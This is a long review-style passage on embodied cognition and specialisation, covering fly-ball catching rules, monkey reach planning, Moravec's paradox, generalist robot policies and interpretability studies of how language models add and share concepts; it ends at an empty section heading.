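A baseball outfielder has to run to a place that the ball won't reach for several seconds, so catching seems to require prediction. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes one such explanation, in which the fielder sees how fast and at what angle the ball leaves the bat, simulates its flight, runs to where it will land and waits.

The physicist Seville Chapman proposed a much simpler rule in 1968. It uses the ball's height above the fielder's eyes divided by its horizontal distance from them, which is the tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up. According to *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics*, the ball is coming straight to the fielder if this ratio grows at a steady rate, will pass overhead if the growth speeds up, and will land in front if the growth slows down.

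Suppose a ball stays in the air for four seconds and lands 60 metres from the bat. For simplicity we can ignore air resistance and the fielder's height, and round gravity to 10 metres per second squared.

| Fielder | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands at 50 metres (ball passes overhead) | 0.43 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Stands at 60 metres (ball arrives) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
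| Stands at 70 metres (ball lands in front) | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Starts at 70 metres, runs in at 2.5 metres per second | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

In the last row the number grows by about 0.29 every second, and the runner reaches the 60-metre mark exactly when the ball does. So a fielder who keeps adjusting his speed to hold the growth steady will arrive on time without knowing where the ball will land. He needs an extra rule for balls hit to one side. *The predictive outfielder* describes two candidates: keep the ball's image moving in a straight line, or keep the ball at a constant bearing.

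Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren tested Chapman's rule in virtual reality in 2009 by changing the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. A fielder who had predicted the landing place from the start of the flight would have run to the wrong spot. The participants instead changed their running as Chapman's rule predicts, and the results did not fit the straight-line rule.

*Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* reports that ordinary participants wearing eye trackers watched the ball almost until they caught it or gave it up as out of reach, even when running close to their top speed. The paper also cites a claim that great fielders such as Willie Mays glance at the ball, predict where it will land, sprint there and wait. Someone who already knew the landing place wouldn't need to keep watching the ball, though he might still do so to check.

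A 2002 experiment seemed to count against the rule. Brouwer and colleagues measured the smallest acceleration people could detect, and concluded that catchers had set off in the right direction before the ball's image showed enough acceleration to detect. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* objects that Brouwer and colleagues left out air resistance. Their argument is considerably weaker for realistic flights.

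Other evidence shows that the rule doesn't fully explain catching. Following it can bring a fielder to the ball, but doesn't show him whether he can get there in time. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, examined whether people judge this from the same information, by reaching their maximum speed or acceleration, and concluded that they don't.

People sometimes also have to intercept a ball they can't see. Gianfranco Bosco and colleagues (2012) had 24 people use a computer mouse to intercept simulated fly balls that vanished about a second before landing. On some flights, the researchers altered the simulated gravity shortly before the ball vanished. People who had never watched such a flight to the end made errors consistent with assuming normal gravity, while those who had seen complete flights partly allowed for the altered motion. Both groups were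 acting on a prediction that depended on what they knew about falling objects. Catching a ball that has vanished is one of Clark and Toribio's representation-hungry problems.

*Computational elements of natural vision* describes an attempt to derive from one method both a rule that needs constant sight of the ball and a prediction that can do without it. Boris Belousov and colleagues modelled a catcher that chooses the best movements it can, given its blurred vision and slow reactions. When the modelled catcher had plenty of time to watch the ball, it behaved as though it were following Chapman's rule or a related one. When its reactions were slow compared with the length of the flight, it predicted instead. An observer therefore can't conclude that a runner has a built-in rule just because the running fits one. The model does not show that people do anything like its calculations.

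### Two reaches at once

A monkey's brain can begin to prepare two reaches before settling on one, rather than first picking a target and then working out how to get the hand there. *Should I stay or should I go?* describes an experiment in which Paul Cisek and John Kalaska recorded from monkeys' brains. Two cues showed a monkey two possible reaches in opposite directions, and after a delay another cue told it which one to make. During the delay, neurons in the dorsal premotor cortex, an area that prepares movements, represented both reaches. When the final cue came, activity for the correct reach grew stronger and activity for the other died away.

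*Three-dimensional reach trajectories as a probe of real-time decision-making* reports that similar recordings from another area suggest monkeys prepare several grips before settling on one. If choosing is a competition between partly prepared movements, it is hard to separate thinking about what to do from getting ready to do it. That would strongly support the view that intelligence is organised around action.

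However, Cisek and Kalaska combined recordings from many attempts. Their average would show both reaches even if the monkey guessed during the delay, preparing only the left reach on half of its attempts and only the right reach on the other half. To tell the difference, researchers need to record many neurons at once and look at single attempts. Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018) did this in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task* and found one plan at a time.

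*Macaque dorsal premotor cortex exhibits decision-related activity* (Wang, Montanède and colleagues, 2019) limits the claim in a different way. The experiment found signs of a decision in this area only when the monkey already knew which movement went with which answer. A monkey might, for example, see that a pattern contains more red than green before it learns whether red means reaching left or right. The judgement about colour is then presumably made elsewhere. So a choice between movements may well be a contest between plans for movement, but some judgements don't involve choosing a movement.

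### Moravec's paradox and the house cat

Hans Moravec, the robotics researcher behind the paradox, wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at perception and movement. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes the passage and gives the usual example of a chess robot, for which choosing the moves is the easy part and moving the pieces is the hard part. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) brings the example up to date. Language models can now solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they can't write down the answer with a pencil. (Physical Intelligence is a company that develops AI for robots.)

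The paradox also appears within robotics. Deepak Pathak, a founder of the robot company Skild, told Fortune (2026) that a backflip is easier for a robot than opening a door. In a backflip the robot only has to control its own body in empty space, and engineers have understood the physics of that for decades. To open a door, it also has to move an object whose handle may be unfamiliar and whose weight it can't measure until it pulls.

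LeCun uses the paradox as an argument about intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports him saying in July 2026 that there are still no domestic robots, and no machine that can do what a house cat does. He concludes that systems trained on text lack something basic, a world model.

The observation seems right, but other explanations fit it too. Rickard, in *Moravec's Paradox*, gives Moravec's own explanation, that abstract reasoning evolved recently on top of much older skills of sensing and moving. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine the older skills, and engineers have to redo that work. A more mundane explanation is that people have published an enormous amount of text but have almost never recorded their finger movements. If so, robots are behind because they lack data, and the kind of learning that works for text might also work for hands once someone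 has collected enough.

Robots may also fail because their hands are poor. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) describes how far robot hands lag behind human ones. Remote control provides a partial test of this explanation. Engineers usually train robots by having a person steer the arms through a task, so the same arms and grippers have already done every task in the training data under human control. If the robot then fails at one of those tasks by itself, the problem is probably its control, not its hardware. This test doesn't cover the many tasks that even a person can't do through a robot.

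The comparison with a cat is also complicated, because some robots can fold laundry but none can jump onto a cluttered shelf, stalk a mouse and land on its feet as a cat can. A cat has a wide range of physical competence that it can rely on in places it has never visited, which present robots lack. Engineers are now trying to give robots some of that range by training one system on many tasks.

### One policy for many tasks

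Engineers used to train a separate policy for each job. If different physical tasks have little in common, training one policy on hundreds of them should waste effort or even hurt performance. Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction at the Toyota Research Institute in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*.

Their robot has two arms fixed at a table. A neural network receives camera images, the positions of the arms and a written instruction. It plans the next 1.6 seconds of movement, carries out the first half of the plan and then plans again. The generalist version, which they call a large behaviour model, learnt by imitation from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. These included the institute's own recordings of 532 tasks and data from other laboratories. For most of the tests, the researchers then fine-tuned it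 on demonstrations of one task. They compared it with a network of the same design that learnt only from the demonstrations of that task.

The people running the robot didn't know which policy was in control, and the trials ran in random order. Before each attempt they laid a photograph of the intended starting scene over the live camera picture and moved the objects until the two matched. Each policy made 50 attempts at each real task and, with a few exceptions, 200 at each simulated one. In all there were 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

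The researchers also repeated some tests under changed conditions. In simulation, they changed the lighting, cameras and colours. On the real robots, they moved the task to a different workstation or added unfamiliar objects and clutter. The table shows how often the fine-tuned generalist had a clearly higher success rate, after allowing for chance.

| Tasks | Conditions | Comparisons | Generalist clearly better |
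|---|---|---|---|
| In the broad training, simulated | usual | 16 | 3 |
| In the broad training, simulated | changed | 16 | 10 |
| In the broad training, real | usual | 3 | 2 |
| In the broad training, real | changed | 5 | 2 |
| New and simple, simulated | usual | 3 | 2 |
| New and simple, simulated | changed | 3 | 3 |
| New and long, real | usual | 5 | 2 |
| New and long, simulated | usual | 5 | 3 |
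| New and long, simulated | changed | 5 | 1 |

The generalist was clearly better in 28 of the 61 comparisons. Most of the others showed no clear difference. Among the 16 simulated tasks from the broad training, the single-task policy was clearly better at one under usual conditions and at a different one under changed conditions. When the researchers pooled the tasks in each set, the fine-tuned generalist did better in every pooled comparison.

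The generalist's advantage was often greatest when conditions had changed. A policy that has seen a mug under only one lamp may treat the lamp's reflection as part of the mug, whereas one that has seen hundreds of objects in many kinds of light has had more chance to learn what to ignore. On the long tasks, success rates under changed conditions were too low for a useful comparison, but the researchers also counted how many steps of each task the robot completed. By that measure, the generalist was clearly better at four of the five tasks.

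In one of the long tasks, the robot had to core an apple, take a knife from a pot and unsheathe it, cut the apple into halves and then slices, wipe the knife, and put it away. In another, it had to set a breakfast table. The generalist managed to set the table, which the single-task policy never did. It got further than the single-task policy even when the researchers fine-tuned it on only 15% of the demonstrations that the single-task policy had received. On the long simulated tasks, the generalist needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to do as well as the single-task policy. Barreiros and colleagues estimated that it needed three to five times fewer demonstrations overall.

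### What breadth contributed and what practice contributed

The generalist had the same demonstrations of the task as the specialist, plus 1,700 hours of other experience. An average demonstration in Toyota's own data lasts about half a minute, so 200 demonstrations come to less than two hours. The study therefore shows that practice at other tasks helps, but not that an hour of it is as useful as another hour on the task itself.

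The saving is also worthwhile only if it is repeated across many tasks. Cutting 200 half-minute demonstrations to 60 saves about 70 minutes. At that rate, it would take roughly 470 tasks to save as many hours as the 545 that the institute recorded, or fewer if the tasks were longer. An employer who needs a robot for only one job might do better to train a specialist.

Without fine-tuning, the generalist had some success under normal conditions at every task it was trained on, so one network can learn many physical skills. In simulation, its overall success rate was about the same as the single-task policies'. On the real robots, it was no better than they were at any task and clearly worse in three of eight comparisons.

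Part of that loss may come from trouble following instructions rather than from a lack of physical skill. Many of the simulated scenes looked the same at the start whatever the task was, so the robot had to rely on the instruction. Barreiros and colleagues think their network's small language component made it bad at this, and in one test they saw it start a task that nobody had asked for. Unlike a specialist, a system with many skills has to select the right one, just as people have to choose among heuristics.

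This evidence partly supports both sides of the argument about specialisation. Goldfeder and colleagues expect an adaptable learner to produce specialists, and the best policies in the Toyota study were specialists, each fine-tuned for one task. But their broad training helped them. If unlike tasks had mainly competed for the network's capacity, policies trained on only one task should have performed best.

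It is less certain whether variety itself was responsible. The researchers also repeated the broad training with a quarter of their tasks, half of them, all of them, and all of them plus the outside data. When they fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations for a new task, every increase in the earlier training clearly improved the results. The differences mattered less when demonstrations of the new task were plentiful. Because more tasks also meant more hours, the experiment could not separate the effects of the two.

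There are other reasons for caution. A programming error scaled some of the generalist's training data wrongly. A corrected version did better under changed conditions in a smaller simulated test, so the published results may understate the generalist's advantage. When turning a cup upside down in simulation, the fine-tuned generalist succeeded in only 33.5% of 200 attempts, because in 89 of them the robot never moved. The researchers also did not test how much the results would vary if they trained the same network again.

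They warn that many robotics papers may be reporting noise, and a rough calculation supports this. If two policies each succeed about half the time, 50 attempts with each can reliably tell them apart only if their success rates differ by about 20 percentage points or more. With 10 attempts each, the difference would have to be over 40 points.

### Unfamiliar homes, objects and bodies

The Toyota robots worked at tables, mostly in laboratories, but a household robot would have to cope with homes it has never seen. *RoboColosseum* (2026) describes π0.5, a policy that Physical Intelligence released in 2025, as combining data from several kinds of robot with material from the web so that it can handle objects in such homes. As the company added training data from more places, the robot performed better in new homes. With data from about 100 places, it performed nearly as well as a version trained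 in the test homes themselves. The robot could thus generalise to new homes, but the chores were still familiar ones, such as putting dishes in a sink.

The most ambitious claims of 2026 concern new objects and new robots. *π0.7* (2026) reports that its policy folded laundry on a type of robot for which it had no laundry training, and operated an air fryer. Robots differ in the length of their arms and the position of their joints, so the movements that fold a shirt on one will not fold it on the other. The policy must therefore have learnt something about folding that is partly independent of the arms. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) claims a similar transfer to new surroundings, tasks and robots without further training. The user only replaces a written description of the robot, which states how its arms are arranged and how often it receives commands.

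These results come from the developers themselves, and outsiders have not yet checked them in blind trials like Toyota's. Newman warns against relying on demonstration videos, which may show the one success in a hundred attempts. *Action Images* (2026), which appeared in the same month as *π0.7*, describes generalist policies as limited to fairly narrow ranges of tasks and as struggling in new environments without extra training. But the paper was presenting a rival method, which was a reason to stress the failings of existing ones, just as developers have a reason to stress their own successes.

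*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that changing the camera's position, or where the robot and the objects start, usually harms the performance of such policies more than new lighting or a new background does. A person who tilts her head still knows where the cup is, but a policy that learnt to connect pictures directly with movements may lose track of it when the camera moves, because every object has shifted in the picture while the correct movement of the arm has stayed the same. Training on more viewpoints should reduce the problem, though LeCun would expect a world model that represents where things are in space to work better.

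## What happens inside brains and neural networks as they solve tasks

The Toyota study showed that one network can learn hundreds of physical tasks, but a robot's behaviour doesn't reveal how much of the network those tasks share. The same parts might guide the arms in slicing an apple and in setting a table, or the network might hold many small, largely unrelated routines. To study this kind of sharing in brains, researchers measure activity during different tasks and examine people with brain injuries. In artificial networks, they can also change a few numbers in the middle of a computation and see how the answer changes.

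### Modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the idea of a specialised mental mechanism its best-known form in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Fodor's kind of module deals with one kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and makes no use of what the person knows about other things. He called this last property encapsulation. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length have arrowheads at their ends, pointing outwards on one line and inwards on the other. The second line looks longer even to someone who has just measured both.

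Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but that reasoning was not, because almost any belief can turn out to be relevant to any other. A detective may need to know about train timetables, poisons and a cousin's debts to solve one murder. Cosmides and Tooby proposed modules for reasoning too, such as one for detecting cheaters.

Being domain-specific and being encapsulated are separate properties. A tax accountant who answers only tax questions is domain-specific, but is not encapsulated if they can consult any book in the library. Most evidence from brain scans is about domain specificity, since it shows which tasks a region responds to, not what information the region can draw on.

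### A region for faces

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which rises where neurons have been more active. In 1997, Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun used it to compare people's responses to faces and to common objects. In 12 of 15 people, a patch on the underside of the brain was clearly more active for faces than for objects.

Activity alone couldn't show that people need this patch to recognise faces, but cases of brain damage suggest that people have a specialised mechanism for recognising them. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces but can still recognise most objects. A man known as C.K. recognised faces normally but had great trouble with objects. As with D.F. and the people with optic ataxia, these opposite patterns of loss point to separate mechanisms.

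Isabel Gauthier and colleagues questioned whether the brain's face region is specifically for faces. In 2000 they found that it responded more strongly to birds in bird experts and to cars in car experts. The region may therefore specialise in telling apart similar members of a familiar category, which would explain its response to faces, since nearly everyone is an expert on them. If so, experience produced at least part of the specialisation, and a learner that started out more general could develop it.

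### Reasoning without language

Language also has its own brain regions, which respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. *Commentary on "The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension"* (Caplan, 2014) summarises Evelina Fedorenko's case that this language system is stable across people, occasions and languages, and anatomically separate from the regions that become more active as a task gets harder.

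In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men who could still do arithmetic despite severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. The men had trouble working out from a sentence's grammar whether a man had killed a lion or the lion had killed the man. Yet they could do subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered and solve problems with brackets, which have a grammar of their own. This is evidence against the view, held by many philosophers and psychologists, that language makes complex thought possible, which implies that a person who lost language would lose much of their reasoning too.

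These men's cases show that an adult can still calculate after losing most of his grammar. The language system therefore looks like a specialised mechanism, and at least some reasoning must happen outside it. But the men had used language for decades before their injuries, so their cases don't show that anyone could learn arithmetic without it.

### Regions that respond to every hard task

The neuroscientist John Duncan and his colleagues have identified a set of regions, mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes, that become active in many kinds of difficult task. They call it the multiple-demand network. According to *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, these tasks include holding information in mind, suppressing a response and switching attention. The paper suggests that the tasks might be alike because any complex activity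 has stages, and at each stage a person must select the right operations and exclude the others. People make more mistakes as the number of rules grows, even if they know that some of the rules don't currently apply.

This is the best candidate in the brain for a domain-general mechanism, and it resembles the control processes in Kovacs and Conway's explanation of g. But more than one network may produce g. *Fractionating Human Intelligence* links different components of intelligence to different brain networks, and uses simulations to argue that a general factor appears because most tests use several of these networks at once.

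Scans of brain activity can't show which regions a task depends on. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues point out in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (2022) that language often activates both sides of the brain, although the effects of brain damage show that it usually depends on the left. A region may become active because it receives information about the task, or because the person is trying harder, without contributing to the answer. To find out whether a region is necessary, researchers need to study people in whom it has stopped working.

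Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, studied 80 people with damage to part of the brain's outer layer. They measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve problems for which earlier learning is of little use. Damage predicted a loss of this ability only when it was inside the multiple-demand regions.

Some language regions lie right next to multiple-demand regions, so an injury can easily affect both. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (2018), Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues separated the effects of damage to the two systems using maps made from scans of healthy people. They gave each patient a damage total for each system. If 60% of the healthy people had shown multiple-demand activity at a given point in the brain, damage there added 0.6 to the patient's multiple-demand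 total. The researchers then estimated how much fluid intelligence each patient had lost by comparing their current scores with a prediction based on their age and their ability to read unusual words, which usually survives brain damage.

| Damage to | Correlation with change in fluid intelligence | Correlation with verbal fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-demand system | −0.30 | 0.17 |
| Language system | 0.04 | −0.28 |

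A negative number means that more damage went with worse performance. Verbal fluency here is the number of words beginning with a given letter that a person can produce in a minute, adjusted for their fluid intelligence. The two kinds of damage had opposite patterns of effects. The study left out people with obvious aphasia, which might have hidden an effect of severe language damage on reasoning, but the language damage among the remaining participants was enough to reduce fluency.

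The correlations are modest. Damage to multiple-demand regions accounted for about 9% of the variation in how much fluid intelligence patients had lost. With 80 patients, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.09 and −0.49.

### A larger study that disagrees

Cipolotti and colleagues tested 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain, using 12 problems from a difficult version of the matrices test.

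| Group | People | Average score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 165 | 8.67 |
| Damage mainly in left frontal lobe | 69 | 7.71 |
| Damage mainly in right frontal lobe | 77 | 6.49 |
| Damage mainly elsewhere on the left | 39 | 8.00 |
| Damage mainly elsewhere on the right | 42 | 8.14 |

Only the two frontal groups did clearly worse than healthy people, and the right frontal group did worst. Among the 176 patients with usable scans, those with multiple-demand damage did not differ clearly from those without it, and the extent of that damage did not predict their scores. Cipolotti and colleagues also argue that the earlier evidence was limited, since Woolgar's 2010 sample included only nine people with parietal damage. Multiple-demand damage correlated with performance at −0.65 in those nine people, but at only −0.06 in the larger study's parietal group.

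The newer study has its own weaknesses. Only 23 patients with scans had no damage to the multiple-demand network, too few for a good comparison. The researchers measured damage to the network as a percentage of each patient's whole injury. By that measure, a small injury entirely inside the network counts as 100%, while one ten times as large that lies half inside counts as 50%, although it destroys five times as much of the network. Damage to one part of the network, in the right frontal lobe, did predict scores when the researchers analysed the parts separately. They say their results don't exclude Duncan's view.

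The shape of an injury can also mislead studies of this kind. A stroke damages the area that the blocked artery supplied. If one artery supplies two neighbouring regions, a stroke will usually damage both, and the one that has nothing to do with reasoning will seem as important as the one that does. Cipolotti and colleagues tried to separate the two effects statistically, and their result still pointed mainly to the right frontal lobe.

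Both groups find that some frontal regions matter for solving new problems of many kinds. It is much less certain that the parietal part of the network is necessary, or that the network works as a unit. Even the matrices test may involve several abilities. The difference between patients with left and right frontal damage came mostly from three problems in which the natural approach is to see how a pattern progresses. Among the harder problems, the difference was smallest in those that require adding or subtracting shapes.

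Managing everyday activities may depend on something other than fluid intelligence. In *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) describe earlier findings that a loss of fluid intelligence predicts poor performance on several standard laboratory tests of control, but not on a task closer to real life. A person could therefore do well on puzzles and still have trouble organising a day. If intelligence is for action, this counts against treating fluid intelligence as the whole of it.

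### How a language model adds

Researchers can examine an artificial network far more precisely than a brain. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the list to calculate changes, then adds them to it. Units called neurons calculate much of what is added. Each neuron responds to a certain pattern in the list and, when active, makes some outputs more likely and others less likely.

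In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated whether language models do arithmetic by a general method, like the column addition children learn, or by remembering answers. They gave four models short problems such as 226 − 68. They then reran a problem, replacing the activity of one component with its activity during a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If this changed the answer, the component mattered for solving the original problem.

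In Llama 3 8B, the model studied most closely, a few components first copy the two numbers and the operation sign to the position where the answer will appear. Neurons in the second half of the layers then raise the scores of possible answers. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, 1.5% of each layer's total, were enough for nearly normal performance. Most followed a simple rule. For example, one was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range.

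Several rules together can give the answer, though no single rule does. For example, three neurons might respond to 36 + 59, each adding a point to every answer that fits its rule.

| Rule | 85 | 90 | 91 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is between 90 and 99 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The answer is odd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The answer is a multiple of 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

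The correct answer scores one point more than any other, although no neuron has added the numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call this method a "bag of heuristics". To test this explanation, they switched off all the neurons that implemented one rule. Accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on other problems. When they chose a single problem and switched off neurons for the various rules that fitted it, the model was much more likely to get that problem wrong.

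Unlike column addition, the method is not perfectly reliable. On average, slightly more neurons had a rule that fit the problem when the model got it wrong than when it got it right, but together those neurons contributed less to the correct answer.

These neurons are specialised, but there isn't a separate module for each operation. About 45% of the neurons important for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division served that operation alone, and the rest also served at least one other.

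The researchers chose the types of rule themselves after looking at the neurons, so they may have missed patterns that people don't find natural. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the match was more than 60%. The models also process any number up to a certain size, 1,000 in Llama 3, as a single unit. Without separate digits, a model can't easily learn to add in columns, so a model that processes one digit at a time might work differently.

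### An estimate and a last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a substitute for the model from units called features, which are usually easier to interpret, and mapped how the features influenced one another.

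Researchers found that the model adds two numbers using two paths that run at the same time. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model can combine the two results to get the exact answer. This works as long as the estimate is off by less than five.

This fits well with the bag of heuristics. A neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 does a similar job to the first path, and one that favours odd answers or multiples of five does a similar job to the second.

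The last-digit features were also active in texts that looked nothing like a sum. In one, the model had to predict the year in which a journal published its 36th volume, which meant adding 36 to 1959. A rule that only handles adding a 6 and a 9 can thus be used across many subjects, which makes it hard to classify as either domain-general or domain-specific.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the sum, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model had learnt this common human explanation separately from learning to add, which fits Ryle's distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing the rules for doing it.

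### One concept in several languages

The same study contains stronger evidence of sharing. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active each time, including some for smallness and some for opposites. Other features represented the language the answer should be in. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in all three languages.

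A model with separate machinery for each language would not behave like this. Sharing also seems to increase with model size. The proportion of features shared across languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. One would expect this if general concepts save capacity, and it counts against the assumption that every new task takes capacity from the others. But French and Chinese are an easy case, because people use both to talk about the same world. Law and protein folding may have much less in common.

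Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those may be the prompts on which the model happens to work in a way that people can follow.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Shared features don't guarantee that a network has found the principle behind its data. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), using a case in which everyone knows the principle. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as

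$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learnt to predict the planets' next positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. If the network had organised its knowledge around Newton's law, it should have needed only a few examples to get the forces right everywhere, but its predictions were poor. The researchers searched for formulas that described these predictions, and the ones they found made no physical sense and differed between samples of solar systems. They concluded that the network had learnt heuristics that worked for predicting orbits but not for related tasks.

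Johannes Kepler could also predict planets' positions well without Newton's law. He described their paths as ellipses, and the shape and timing of an ellipse are enough to predict where a planet will be next week. The network's training rewarded only this kind of prediction. Predictions based on the orbit and on Newton's law differ only when something changes. Newton's law predicts that if a star suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would leave and never come back. Someone who knew only the old orbit would expect the planet to keep going round.

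The result therefore doesn't conflict with the proof that capable agents with distant goals must contain a world model, because that proof is about agents that have to foresee the effects of their own actions, and this network learnt only from observation. The result supports the more modest idea, which LeCun would welcome, that learning to predict what usually happens can leave a learner unprepared for an intervention. Vafa's network was also small and trained only on orbits, so the experiment can't show what a larger model with broader training would learn.

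### A shared workspace

If a mind consists of specialised parts, they need some way of using one another's results. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed one in the 1980s, called global workspace theory. Many specialised processes run in parallel, mostly without access to what the others are doing. Pieces of information compete to enter a shared workspace, which holds only a few at a time, and every process can use the ones that enter. A driver steers and brakes without much attention, but once she notices a strange smell, she can talk about it, remember where she smelt it before and decide to pull over.

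The theory is partly consistent with both sides of the argument about modules, because it proposes that a domain-general workspace connects domain-specific processes.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that something similar has developed in Anthropic's Claude models. People can usually put the contents of the workspace into words, so for each word the model can produce, the researchers calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to say it, now or later, on average over 1,000 texts. They could then check which of these patterns were present while the model worked, even if it never said the words.

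The researchers asked a language model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated step like this, the same kind of replacement produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

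A workspace should also make the same information available for many purposes. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered each question as if it were about China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, this worked in only 76 of 192 attempts, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the replacement.

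The researchers also tested whether some tasks bypass the workspace. They had the model read a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal activity.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | in Spanish | in Spanish |
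| Say whether the passage changes language partway | yes | yes |

Results were similar for eight passages. The model must therefore hold the information about the language in at least two forms. It can report and reason with one, while the other keeps its sentences in Spanish, much as a fluent speaker can keep speaking Spanish without thinking "this is Spanish" before each word.

Finally, the researchers removed the ten strongest word patterns at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this over a wide range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify whether a text was positive and answer multiple-choice questions on academic subjects about as well as before. But it failed nearly all questions with an unspoken step, and it became worse than Haiku 4.5 at translating and summarising.

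About 25 word patterns are active in the model at a time, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in its activity. Yet for questions with an unspoken step, replacing the part of a concept made up of these patterns changed the answer in 61% of cases, while replacing the much larger remainder changed it in 28%. The second figure fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the remainder from influencing the word patterns further on.

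### Doubts about the comparison

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found everything the theory describes in a language model. They did not show that the rest of the network consists of encapsulated specialists, which is half of the theory's account of brains. Information in the brain's workspace is also supposed to circulate in loops, whereas in a language model it passes through the layers once for each word. Their method finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, so it may miss much of what the model uses.

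Because the researchers looked for patterns defined by their effect on future words, and producing words is the main thing a language model does, they could be expected to find representations directed at output. But the same representations also carry a surprising amount of the reasoning. This gives some support to the idea that thinking uses the same machinery as acting, though the evidence comes from a system that had only one kind of action to learn.

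Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects invited responses from outside experts. Two of these experts, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, worked with Jean-Pierre Changeux to develop the version of global workspace theory that describes how neurons could form a workspace. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey and that the Anthropic report changed partly in response. This scrutiny was useful, but it was not an independent replication of the experiments.

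Hugging Face's *J-Space* is a step in that direction, since it reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download. A small example can confirm that the method picks out sensible words in another company's model, but not that reasoning there depends on them. *J-Space* also stresses that the findings don't show whether Claude has experiences.

The age and size of the models limit all these studies. Nikankin and colleagues' models had between about 6 and 70 billion parameters, and the oldest dates from 2021. All four had to answer immediately, whereas newer models often write out their working first, which changes the internal mechanisms they need. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiment, removing the word patterns did much less harm to Sonnet 4.5's answers to school mathematics problems when it wrote down the steps. A model that writes out a long addition can follow the column method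 exactly and may need its heuristics only for sums like 6 + 9, much like a child who has learnt those sums by heart.

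## Generalist and specialist AI systems compared on the same tasks

The most direct way to measure how much performance a system loses by being general is to give it and a specialist the same tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues' slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. They think it highly unlikely that one system built for both jobs would beat a specialist at either.

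### The protein-and-laundry argument

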